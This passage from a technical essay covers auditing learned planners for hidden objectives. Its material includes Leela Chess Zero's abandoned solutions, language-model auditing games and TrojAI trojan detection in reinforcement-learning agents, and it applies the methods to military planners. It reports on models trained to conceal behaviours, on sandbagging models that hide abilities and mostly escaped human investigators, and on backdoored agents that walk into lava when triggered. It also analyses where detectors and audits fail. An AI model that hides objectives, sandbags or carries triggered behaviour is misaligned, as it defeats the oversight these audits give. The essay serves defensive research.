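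The correct move can appear in an early layer without look-ahead. In this puzzle, four queen captures shared 98% of the probability after layer 0, and one of them happened to be correct. A network with 15 layers also has many chances to pick the right move by luck.

The researchers therefore built a stricter collection of puzzles in which the network ranked the correct first move first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. They also required a weaker network to give that move a probability below 5%, and the full network to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% once the earlier moves had been played. Of the roughly 900,000 Lichess puzzles, 8,648 met these conditions and were classed as forgotten, while 23,601 passed the same difficulty test and were solved. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranked first after the last attention step, so it was the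 final feed-forward part that displaced it. Forgotten puzzles also occur with several other Leela networks.

Jenner and colleagues' experiments gave similar results when repeated on this collection. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Patching showed a clear effect of look-ahead in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles where the relevant squares were distinct.

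To test whether look-ahead put the correct move in first place, rather than only affecting its probability, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was the favourite at layer 13. When they cut the connection in the layer-12 head, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections instead. Also cutting a similar connection in layer 13 raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. These are lower bounds on how often the move's first place depended on look-ahead, because the information may travel by other routes. The network evidently computes some of these solutions by look-ahead and then abandons them, but in other puzzles a preference for checks and captures may have been enough to find the move.

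### Two output heads and two positions

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy head preferred. For this comparison, the value head received the positions after each move, so the result doesn't show that the network finds the correct move from the original position and the policy head fails to use it.

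At the puzzle position, the two heads agree. On average, the value head gives the forgotten puzzles a 21.6% chance of a win, 42.1% of a draw and 36.3% of a loss. After the correct move, the chance of a win rises to 75.6%. In the queen-capture puzzle, it rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

Sandmann and colleagues explain the low starting value with the Bellman equation. A value function for the network's own play should satisfy

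$$V(s)=\sum_m\pi(m\mid s)\,V(s_m),$$

where $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, valued from the same player's side. On average, the policy gives the correct move a probability of 16.9%, and a win is then about 75.7% likely, which contributes 12.8 percentage points. The other moves bring the total to 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. Its estimate is about right for a player who usually misses the winning move.

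An auditor could misread this low value just as they could misread a PPO critic's. Comparing the two heads at a single position would not reveal the problem. The auditor has to play each candidate move and run the network on the resulting position to get a new value, as the tree search does.

### Steering against safe play

Of the forgotten puzzles, those whose solutions the network abandons, 87.3% involve a sacrifice. The correct first move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%, but in 68.3% the network selects a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network generally tends towards safe play, and looked for this tendency in ordinary positions.

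For concepts, they used the hand-designed features of Stockfish 8, the 2016 version. Each concept $c$, such as king safety, gives a position a number. A layer's preference for the concept is the average change that its policy would produce:

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m\pi_\ell(m)\,[c(s_m)-c(s)]$$

Suppose an attacking move lowers the safety of the player's own king by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a preference of −30, and one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9 has a preference of +5. This measures which kind of move a layer makes more probable, whereas the probes on AlphaZero measured what the network represents.

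Across 10,000 positions from computer chess games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, while their preference for moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king declined.

This shift could still be unrelated to the forgotten puzzles. To test for a causal link, the researchers calculated how a small change in a layer's activations would alter the final policy's preference for a concept. They averaged this over ordinary positions to get a direction $\hat v$, and added it to the activations of every square:

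$$h'_\ell=h_\ell+\alpha\,\bar n_\ell\,\hat v$$

Here $\bar n_\ell$ is the typical size of the activations in that layer, and a negative $\alpha$ makes the concept matter less. The best setting reduced the emphasis on the opponent's threats at layer 13, with $\alpha=-0.5$. On a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved, raising the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Choosing the strength on half the puzzles and testing it on the other half gave almost the same result. The setting also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which weren't used to choose it.

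Random directions had a much smaller effect, so disturbing the network isn't enough to explain the gain. But part of the gain could come from favouring checks, captures and sacrifices in general. The solutions to 98.3% of forgotten puzzles begin with one of these moves, so any edit that favours them will solve more of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found that concepts that pick out these moves tend to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45. However, steering with the concept of the opponent's threats exceeded the prediction from this relationship by more than steering with any of the other 30 concepts.

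With the edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so the edit does more than recover solutions that an earlier layer found and later layers dropped. The edit is also large, at half the typical size of the activations. Testing the edited network on positions where a sacrifice looks promising but fails would show how much of the improvement comes from better judgement and how much from a bias towards sacrifices, which the puzzles reward.

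A second steering experiment supports the claim that the edit weakens the final override. When the researchers increased the network's weight on the opponent's exposed king at layer 2, it solved 92.1% of the general puzzles. In the forgotten puzzles recovered this way, the correct move's probability changed little through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the final layer. If steering had mainly helped the network find the solution, the gain should have appeared earlier.

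### The training target

The policy head was trained to match the share of visits each move received in a search, not to solve puzzles. If the search itself had favoured the quiet moves, the network would only have been matching its training target by favouring them too.

Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the self-play search on every puzzle with the settings used to generate the training data. On the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, and that move was the most visited in 99.4% of cases. If these positions had appeared in training, they would have pushed the policy head strongly towards the solution. The researchers conclude that the failure lies in the network rather than in its training target.

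They also compared the policies from layer 13 and the final layer using the training loss, where lower is better:

| Puzzles | Loss at layer 13 | Loss at the final layer | Layer 13 closer to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 1.716 | 2.223 | 77.5% |
| Solved | 1.026 | 0.523 | 7.3% |

The final layer worsens the network's answers on the forgotten puzzles and improves them on the solved ones. The researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the final layer got them right, so some difference of this kind was inevitable. The table still suggests why training could produce such a layer. Training lowers the average loss over the positions that occur in self-play, so a tendency that helps in most of them can persist even if it does harm in rare ones. The positions in the forgotten puzzles most likely never occurred. As in CoinRun, the training signal was correct, but the training data included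 few or no cases where the wrong tendency was penalised.

In normal use, the search corrects most of the mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues gave the engine different budgets, measured in nodes of the search tree, and compared the usual policy prior with one read from layer 13. The table shows how often the engine played the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles:

| Search budget (nodes) | Prior from the final layer | Prior from layer 13 |
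|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The search recovers because it reaches positions after the sacrifice, where the value head is much more accurate. A policy network used without search does not get this correction.

### A checkmate with a probability of 28.8%

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar mistake in a different Leela network, called BT4, by a method that does not start from a list of human concepts. They trained a sparse substitute for every attention and feed-forward part. For a feed-forward part with input $x$, the substitute, called a transcoder, computes

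$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_Ex+b_E),\qquad \hat y=W_Dz+b_D,$$

where $\mathrm{TopK}$ keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, but a transcoder predicts what the layer will do with them, so its entries, or features, can stand for steps in the computation. A related method does the same for attention.

The researchers guessed what individual features meant and tested the guesses with rules. Two features in layer 14 seem especially relevant to an auditor looking for an objective. One is active when the predicted value is above 0.8, close to a certain win, and the other when it is below −0.8. The rule for the first feature held in 89.9% of the cases where the feature was active (precision), and the feature was active in 41.6% of the cases the rule covered (recall). For the low-value feature, precision was 83.1% and recall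 was 77.7%.

These features are less informative about the objective than their labels suggest. The rule uses the network's predicted value, so a match shows that the feature tracks this prediction, not what the prediction is based on. An agent that valued safe positions for their own sake could also have a high-value feature. Because recall is low, other features must carry the same information in many winning positions, so ablating this feature might change little.

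Lin and colleagues learned more by following the features through a single decision. In their main example, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

The network represents why the checkmate works. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and weakening the features that represent this protection lowered the probability of the move, to 0.7% in the strongest test. The black rook on f7 does not defend h7, but copying a feature for rook protection onto that square lowered the probability to 9.3%.

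The obstacle was a white pawn on g2 with no obvious connection to the attack. Removing the pawn raised the probability of checkmate to 91.7%, and zeroing the feature that detects it raised it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes the network give too much weight to defence and too little to an immediate win.

The pawn clearly has an effect, but how it produces that effect is less clear. The feature marks the player's own pawns in the first layer, so zeroing it amounts to hiding the pawn, much as subtracting the cheese vector usually amounted to hiding the cheese. The tests of the intermediate steps had small effects. For example, copying a feature for rook threats from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture only from 35.8% to 32.6%. Most of the jump from 28.8% to 90.6% remains unexplained.

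The method also shows that the network relies on mostly different features for its two most likely moves. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each move. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7.05% of the distinct features across both sets. Much of the computation behind a decision is therefore specific to one move, and an auditor who traced only the chosen move could miss the computation supporting the other.

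### Is safe play a second objective?

The objective someone would infer for Leela depends on which part of the network they examine. In the queen-capture puzzle, the policy at layer 12 looks aggressive, while the final policy looks cautious. The value head, when used to evaluate the position after each move, scores the winning move highest.

The middle layers provide the weakest evidence of the three. Their policies come from an experiment that stops the computation early, and the network never plays those moves. Layer 12 also plays far worse chess than the final layer, so its more aggressive play does not show the network's true objective.

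The tendency towards safety in the move the network finally plays is a stronger candidate for an objective. It appears across many positions, makes the network miss winning moves, and weakens when researchers intervene to counter it. Safe play could count as an objective under a purely behavioural definition. But safe moves usually help to win, and a network that cannot calculate every line may favour them for that reason. Its only objective would then be to win, and it would be misjudging how to do so.

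The second description better fits the engine as a whole. The engine is more likely to play the winning sacrifice when it searches more, which suggests that missing the sacrifice is an error rather than a preference, as with KataGo's rings.

It is unclear whether the policy network alone fails to identify the sacrifice or identifies it but selects another move. The value head's estimate at the puzzle position is low, but it would be low in either case because the head predicts the result of the network's own play.

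A better test would vary how easy the win is to find while keeping the safe alternative equally attractive. Researchers could build matched positions with a forced checkmate in four, three, two and one moves, and measure how often the network chooses the safe move. If the tendency to play safe is a substitute for calculation, it should fade as the checkmate gets closer and almost disappear when one move ends the game, whereas a preference for safety would persist even then. Each position would also need a twin in which the attack narrowly fails, to make sure that the network isn't just playing every available check.

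The position studied by Lin and colleagues shows that some caution can remain when checkmate is one move away. But it is a single position, chosen because the network did not clearly favor one move, and removing one pawn made the network play the checkmate. A large set of matched positions would be fairly easy to produce, because an ordinary chess engine can verify every forced checkmate.

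## Testing the methods on agents with planted objectives

The researchers who found goal representations in the maze and Heist agents largely knew what to look for. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* used a task with only two hidden rules, partly so that the experimenter would know which rule was active and could check the features against it.

An auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know in advance what the objective is. A blind test measures how much this matters. One group trains a network to pursue some objective, and a second group tries to find it without being told what it is. If the second group also receives networks with no planted objective, the test measures false alarms as well.

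### Auditing games with language models

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model. Three of the four found the objective.

Two techniques from that study, both reused in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), depend on the model's ability to write. In user persona sampling, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may bring out information the model has learned to withhold as an assistant. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. Neither technique has a counterpart for an agent that outputs only moves.

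Training data is also less informative for a planner than for a language model, whose training documents may describe its objective in words. A planner's training record consists of situations, moves and rewards. The record would show whether the agent had been rewarded for the wrong thing, but the maze agent's record would show only rewards for cheese, not its attraction to the corner.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 language models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to admit to it. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many replies, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a country, may appear only in particular contexts. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success.

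The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for text completion, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models but made little difference to others, and sparse autoencoders helped little with any model. Even when a tool produced good evidence, the investigator sometimes used the tool too little, mistook noise for a signal or failed to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. Forming the right hypothesis is probably harder with a planner, where the evidence is a grid of numbers rather than a sentence.

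All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the investigator was always right to suspect one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by including harmless models. One team prepared five language models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability by underperforming on certain tests. The other three did not sandbag but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to mislead the investigators.

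The investigators spent 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying prompts and training probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

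In Taylor and colleagues' study, probes for deception pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to the planted habits. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding an ability. The researchers caution that one team of investigators and ten models, including those from a trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

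Planners can have misleading habits without anyone planting them, as the Sokoban agent's early circles show.

### Detecting triggers in agents that use no language

TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, held blind tests on reinforcement-learning agents. The tests concerned trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a network and that appear only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme and its results.

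In one task, the agent has to cross a grid to a goal square without stepping into lava. A compromised agent behaves normally until it sees the trigger, then heads for the lava. In another task, the agent has to remember an object and later go to the matching one. In a third, a simulated wheeled robot has to drive to a target and avoid an obstacle. Some triggers are patterns that could occur naturally in the environment, so a compromised agent's input would not necessarily look abnormal.

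The evaluators gave teams a set of labelled agents for building detectors and kept the test agents on a closed server. A detector took a network as input and returned the probability that the network was compromised. The evaluators held back another set of agents to check whether teams had overfitted their detectors to the test set.

| Task | Agents | Detectors included | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
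| Crossing randomly placed lava (2023) | 296 | 19, from 5 teams | 0.989 |
| Remembering an object (2024) | 48 | 17, from 5 teams | 0.947 |
| Driving to a target (2024) | 80 | 8, from 4 teams | 0.950 |

ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen compromised agent a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The averages include only detectors that met a minimum standard, so they reflect what good entries achieved. These detectors classified about 87% of agents correctly in the memory task and about 90% in the driving task, but accuracy counts missed trojans and false alarms together as errors.

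A team at SRI International built a detector that works without the trigger. It takes ordinary states $s$ and calculates

$$J(s)=\frac{\partial\,(\ell(s),V(s))}{\partial s},$$

where $\ell$ stands for the network's scores for the possible actions and $V$ for its value estimate. The entries of $J$ give the amount by which each output would change if one part of the input changed slightly. A second network, trained on agents known to be clean or compromised, then classifies the agent from these sensitivities and from how random its actions are. In one example, nearby lava counted against moving towards it in a clean agent but had no such effect in a compromised one.

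This detector reached an ROC-AUC of 0.99 with lava in a fixed layout and 0.98 with randomly placed lava, without any adjustment for the second task. The trojans therefore left traces even in states without a trigger, where the agents might have behaved normally. But the detector does not identify the trigger or what the agent would do in response. It learned from agents with similar trojans, so its success is weak evidence that it would detect other kinds of objectives.

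The detector measures how outputs depend on inputs and does not read activations. TrojAI researchers tried two methods that read activations, both on language models. Linear probes distinguished inputs that activated a trojan from other inputs with a median ROC-AUC of 0.993, using the best layer for each trojan. The researchers had to know the trigger to train these probes. Sparse autoencoders do not require this knowledge, but the results were inconclusive because the active features also changed from one harmless input to another.

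Trojans were harder to detect in agents that performed well on the ordinary task. In the memory task, the detectors were right about 95% of the time for agents that earned less reward in clean episodes and 85% for those that earned more. One trigger pattern apparently occurred in only one agent, and just 5 of the 17 detectors classified that agent correctly. The good results also did not extend to language models, where a later test gave a ROC-AUC below 0.6.

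Clean networks caused false alarms when they had learned shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. For an auditor looking for unintended objectives, some of the false alarms would be real discoveries. A CoinRun agent that heads for the end wall counts as clean under TrojAI's rules because nobody planted that goal. Running TrojAI's detectors on such agents would show whether the detectors respond to goal misgeneralization.

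TrojAI's detectors also did not have to identify an objective. A test closer to the one by Marks and colleagues could use the 15 maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese in different regions. Auditors would receive the networks without being told the regions, and would predict in writing where each mouse would go in new mazes before anyone ran the networks on them. Networks trained with the cheese spread widely could serve as controls. Comparing the auditors' predictions with those of a second group working only from behaviour would show how much the internal methods added.

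### Constant and conditional objectives

The maze agent's attraction to the corner influences its moves in ordinary episodes, although an observer notices it only when the cheese is elsewhere. A trojan, by contrast, may have no effect on behaviour until its trigger appears. If the trigger occurs by chance in one in 10,000 episodes, an auditor who watches 1,000 random episodes has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need to watch about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If an attacker controls when the trigger appears, it may never occur in random episodes.

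| Method | Objective active in ordinary episodes | Objective that needs a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that separate rival goals | Works if the right goal is among the candidates | Works only if a test happens to contain the trigger |
| Reading a value function | Can work on levels where the goals differ | Needs states with the trigger, and a value function that responds to it |
| Linear probes | Work for facts that the auditor can label | Need labelled examples with the trigger |
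| Ablation and patching | Can confirm which activations matter | May change nothing while the trigger is absent |
| Sparse autoencoders | May suggest candidates | May have no feature for a trigger missing from the recorded data |
| Searching for inputs that change behaviour | Can reveal unexpected attractions | Can find the trigger, but also finds natural trojans |
| Comparison with known compromised agents | Unlikely to work unless the examples include similar objectives | Worked in TrojAI for similar trojans |

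A tree-search planner's log offers an extra chance to detect a trigger, because the planner may evaluate hundreds of imagined positions before each move. If the trigger affects the evaluator, an unexplained jump in value could appear in the log even if the position that causes it never arises in play.

Searching for inputs is the most direct way to find a rare trigger. The auditor picks an outcome, such as entering the lava, and a program adjusts the input until the agent pursues it. Reese and colleagues call this trigger inversion and consider it arguably the programme's most successful approach, though it requires much more computation than examining the weights. The search also has to stay within situations that can occur when the agent is a planner. It may have to cover a sequence of observations when the agent is recurrent.

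An input that changes the behaviour may still not reveal what the trigger is. In a 2024 contest, teams tried to reconstruct 16 triggers in an image classifier, including four that the organisers kept secret. A hundred people then tried to identify each reconstructed trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. For the entry by TrojAI researchers, 92% recognised the clownfish trigger but only 3% recognised the apple trigger.

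Triggers that work only some of the time may be harder to detect. One study tested detectors built for reliable triggers on language models whose triggers often failed. In a question-answering task, the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, but in another set of models the worst of the top four detectors performed little better than chance.

Reese and colleagues also tested whether agents would learn on their own to behave well while observed and change their behavior later. None did in the simple environments they tried.

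### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

Suppose 1% of agents are compromised, and a detector flags 90% of these but also 5% of clean agents. Among 10,000 agents, it would flag 90 of the 100 compromised agents and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged agents, about 15%, would be compromised.

The same detector would seem much better in a test where half the networks were compromised, as in one of TrojAI's sets of image classifiers, because about 95% of its alarms would be real. An auditor therefore needs to estimate how common compromised agents are outside the test, which is hard to do.

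A high ROC-AUC does not guarantee a low rate of false alarms either. If the scores of clean and compromised agents follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.95 has to flag about 15% of clean agents to catch 90% of compromised ones. If 1% of agents are compromised, about 6% of its alarms would be real. With an ROC-AUC of 0.989 and the same catch rate and share of compromised agents, it would flag about 2.5% of clean agents, and roughly a quarter of its alarms would be real.

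Testing the flagged agents again helps if the second test makes different mistakes. In the first example, an independent test with the same error rates would leave 81 compromised agents and about 25 clean ones flagged, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be real. But two detectors that react to the same natural trojan are not independent, so it would be better to follow an alarm with a different kind of evidence, such as an input that makes the agent pursue the suspected objective.

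The first detector would pass 9,415 agents, including 10 compromised ones. A clean result would therefore reduce the probability that an agent is compromised from 1% to about 0.1%. This reduction depends on the 90% detection rate, which the auditor can measure only on the kinds of objective that someone has planted for the test. If the detector caught only 20% of objectives of some other kind, a clean result would reduce a 1% probability of such an objective to 0.84%.

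## Applying the methods to military planners

Researchers know so much about Leela Chess Zero and the maze agents in large part because anyone can download the former or retrain the latter. Armed forces are building planners from similar parts but publish far less. Their systems also differ greatly from one another, so an auditor first has to find out which component makes the decisions and whether that component uses language.

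### What the systems are built from

The best-known example of learned policies without language is in air combat. DARPA (2023), the US military's research agency, reports that an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator in August 2020. Agents later flew a real modified F-16, the X-62A, against a human pilot in another F-16. DARPA's *ACE* dates these demonstrations to 2023 and 2024, and DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights. The announcements describe the flights but not how the networks were designed.

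The US Army Research Laboratory has published much more about its "artificial commanders". *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes two of them. Both were trained on a scenario called TigerClaw, in which a Blue force must cross a riverbed with few crossing points and defeat a Red force. One commander learned in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II and the other in OpSim, a military simulator. Both are recurrent networks trained with actor-critic algorithms, and they output only orders to units.

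In StarCraft II, the commander gained 10 points for crossing the riverbed and 10 for destroying a Red unit, and lost 10 for retreating across it or losing a Blue unit. In OpSim, it gained or lost 1 point for a destroyed unit and 0.5 points for a damaged one, and at every step lost 0.01 points for each kilometre to its destination. The trained OpSim commander lost 0.4 units per battle on average, compared with about 4 for a commander that followed experts' rules.

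SCEPTER, another DARPA programme, searches for courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. DARPA's *SCEPTER* describes running scenarios with up to 10,000 agents in simplified models at 10,000 to 100,000 times real speed. Only a few of the best plans go on to detailed simulators and human reviewers.

*3 ways DARPA aims to tame 'strategic chaos' with AI* (Breaking Defense, 2023) describes the different designs that three contractors started with. Charles River Analytics combines experts' rules of thumb with machine learning. At Parallax Advanced Research, experts draw a flowchart of situations and options, each situation gets a positive or negative value, and an algorithm explores the paths. BAE Systems trains a fast imitation of an existing military simulator and uses it to train a learning algorithm. An auditor could read much of the objective of Parallax's planner directly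 from the flowchart.

Language models do the planning in COA-GPT, another Army project. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo the TigerClaw mission and the position of every unit. The model wrote a description of its strategy and one command for each Blue unit, and StarCraft II simulated the battle. The best version, with two rounds of human feedback, scored 3.4% below a human expert. It needed no training on the scenario, whereas the strongest reinforcement-learning agent in the comparison had trained on 112,000 simulated battles.

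The Pentagon describes Thunderforge as a combination of language models, AI-driven simulations and "interactive agent-based wargaming" (quoted in Defense One, 2025). The agents will query databases and run military simulations, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*.

| System | What produces the plan | Text channel | Latest public status | Missing from the public descriptions |
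|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A agents | Learned policies | None described | Flights in 2023 and 2024 | Network design |
| Army command agents | Recurrent policy networks | None | Research published in 2021 | The trained networks |
| SCEPTER | Search, expert rules and learned models | None described | BAE in a second phase | Scenarios, scores and most results |
| COA-GPT | Language model, with a simulator to test plans | Yes | Experimental in July 2026 | Details of the current components |
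| Thunderforge | Language-model agents that call simulations | Yes | In use at two commands, according to its vendor | How the simulations score plans |

The status of some of these systems is uncertain. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning* describes SCEPTER as classified. The 2026 budget request cut SCEPTER's old budget line to zero, but HigherGov's *Command, Control and Communications Systems* explains that DARPA was moving that line's work to new ones, so the cut does not mean that the programme ended. The evidence that Thunderforge is in use comes from Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement by the company that leads the project. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* reports that researchers can easily swap COA-GPT's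 components, so an audit of one version may not apply to the next.

### Questioning the language component

Some systems combine a language model with a separate planner that doesn't use one. Gallatin AI (2026) sells a planner that uses machine learning to recommend supply movements, and a generative AI platform from Scale AI will check its recommendations for US Army Europe and Africa. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports that Maven, the Pentagon's main system for analysing battlefield data, relies on Anthropic's Claude for its plain-English interface.

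When an auditor asks such a language model why the planner chose a plan, its fluent answer can depend only on the information it receives. Suppose it receives only the chosen plan and its score. In the earlier war game, an evaluator that penalised casualties and one that misjudged the chances of winning both led the planner to choose Y, with the same score. In both cases, the language model could correctly point out that Y has low casualties, but in the second case casualties had no effect on the choice.

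The language model is more useful if it can rerun the search with different casualty figures. Each rerun is an experiment, and the auditor should check the results instead of relying on the model's explanation.

A language model can also change the planner's objective if it incorrectly converts a commander's written intent into weights and constraints. The auditor can catch this fairly easily by logging the weights and constraints and comparing them with what the commander wrote.

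Questions are more relevant in COA-GPT, where the language model writes the plan itself. The model is instructed to write an overview explaining why the plan can succeed and how it balances cost and risk. But StarCraft II executes only the commands, so an auditor should check whether they do what the overview describes.

### What the game experiments relied on

In the maze and Sokoban networks, each channel was laid out like the board, and researchers could find the cheese or the plan by looking at the channels. The StarCraft II commander has this layout only in its convolutional layers, which process 20 input grids of 64×64 squares before the network merges everything into one list of numbers. The OpSim commander receives no grids, only 17 features such as position, ammunition, and the distance and direction to the goal.

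An auditor of the OpSim commander would have to use probes and compare their results with those of probes on the raw input, which already includes the direction of the goal. Without grids, the auditor also could not notice an unexpected pattern by eye.

The maze agent observed the whole maze, but the OpSim commander receives only what its units' sensors detect. It may avoid a valley because it predicts an ambush there or because it has learned to avoid valleys in general. The simulator contains the true positions of all units, so an auditor can rerun the battle with the valley empty and fully visible to the commander. If the commander still avoids the valley, a predicted ambush is probably not the reason. Goecks and colleagues switched the "fog of war" on and off in their StarCraft II experiments, so this test would be easy to run there. It would be less reliable for a commander that had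 always trained with fog, because full visibility would be unfamiliar to it.

A military planner also has to coordinate many units. TigerClaw has 16 Blue units, and OpSim offers 12 actions, so if every unit could take any action there would be about $12^{16}\approx1.8\times10^{17}$ combinations at each step. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) describes a search method for such problems that picks an action for each unit separately and then combines them into one joint action. Even a long search tries only a tiny fraction of the combinations. In chess, an unvisited move is usually one that the policy prior ranked low, but here the search may have missed a combination by chance. The auditor can still change one unit's order at a time, while keeping the others fixed, to see which orders the score depends on.

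In the maze, the researchers knew that the cheese and the corner were the main candidates for the goal. For a planner, the mission score supplies the first candidates, but training on a single map adds others. In TigerClaw, the final objective is always in the same place on the eastern side of the map. A commander that trained only on that map might have learned to capture the objective, to go east, or to go wherever the Red artillery usually is. Mirroring the map would separate the first two, and moving the artillery would test the third.

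Reruns can take less time than one might expect. The OpSim commander fought 212,000 training battles in 44 hours on 39 parallel workers, or about 80 a minute. Mini and colleagues ran their mouse in 10,000 mazes, and the same number of test battles would take about two hours at the OpSim rate.

If a behaviour did not occur in 21 similar and independent real flights, it could still occur in up to 13% of such flights, at 95% confidence. BAE's approach uses a fast, simplified simulator and relies on experts to decide which details it can leave out. If they leave out damage to bridges, for example, no number of reruns will show whether the planner tries to preserve bridges.

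The last condition is the network's size. Researchers could inspect every channel of the Sokoban agent's memory by hand. The StarCraft II commander, with two convolutional layers on each of its image inputs, is probably small enough to inspect the same way. In one of Leela's much larger networks, even automated methods left most of one pawn's effect on a decision unexplained. An auditor of a large planner should expect to explain particular decisions rather than the whole network.

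### Auditing a planner part by part

Consider a hypothetical planner for crossing a river with 16 units. It has a hand-written mission score, a learned evaluator that predicts the final score from a position in mid-battle, a learned policy prior that proposes orders, and a tree search that combines them. Each part requires a different test and different access:

| Part | Reading to attempt | Access needed | If the test finds something | If it finds nothing |
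|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | Compare its ranking of finished battles with commanders' rankings | Source code | The written objective is wrong | The learned parts may still pursue something else |
| Evaluator | Compare its predictions with simulated results, then patch activations to locate the cause | Weights and simulator | It favours something other than the final score, or misjudges some battles | It is accurate in battles like those tested |
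| Policy prior | Repeat the search with equal priors | Weights, search code and training record | The prior kept good options out of the search | The prior alone did not decide this case |
| Search | Vary the number of simulations and check plans for impossible moves | Planner and simulator | The choice depends on computing time or a fault in the simulator | The cause is probably in another part |

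The mission score is the easiest place to start, because an auditor can analyze it without examining a network. Suppose it gives 10 points for each unit that crosses and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracts 10 for each unit lost, much like the TigerClaw score. A plan that gets all 16 units across, destroys 12 enemy units and loses 8 of its own scores $160+120-80=200$. A plan that gets all 16 across, destroys 3 and loses none scores 190. The planner should therefore choose the first plan, even though it loses half the force. Raising the penalty for a lost unit to 12 would reverse this choice, but it would also change many others. Goecks and colleagues found that their commanders would sacrifice units for a higher final reward, and that this was hard to correct by adjusting penalties.

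A per-step penalty needs the same check. In OpSim, a unit 20 kilometres from its goal lowers the score by 0.2 points per step, so five steps at that distance lower it as much as the unit's destruction would. If destroyed units no longer incur the penalty, losing a stuck unit early can give a better score than keeping it, much as the Crafter agent's reward favoured walking into lava.

Suppose the score is acceptable but the planner behaves strangely. It trained on a map where the northern bridge was lightly defended. The auditor moves the defenders to the northern bridge, and the planner still crosses there. The evaluator predicts a score of 165 for the northern route and 150 for the southern one. When the simulator plays both routes to the end many times with a fixed policy, the northern route averages 130 and the southern one 150. The evaluator therefore overestimates the northern route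 by 35 points.

The auditor then replaces the evaluator with these simulated results, replaces the prior with equal probabilities, and tries every combination:

| | Original prior | Equal priors |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluator | North | North |
| Simulated results | North | South |

Correcting only the prior or only the evaluator doesn't change the chosen route. The original prior gives the southern route such a low probability that the search never tries it, and the original evaluator scores the northern route higher. An auditor who tested one part at a time would conclude that neither was at fault, although each is sufficient to cause the mistake.

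The auditor still has to find out what the evaluator's 35 points represent. The evaluator may predict that battles at the northern bridge will go well, or it may have learned to assign value to the bridge regardless of the outcome there. As in the war game, battles that are already decided can distinguish these explanations. If two decided battles have the same final score and differ only in which bridge the units used, an evaluator that predicts the score should rate them equally. A gap of 35 points would mean that it assigns value to the bridge itself. Patching activations from one position into the other could then locate the part of the network responsible for the gap.

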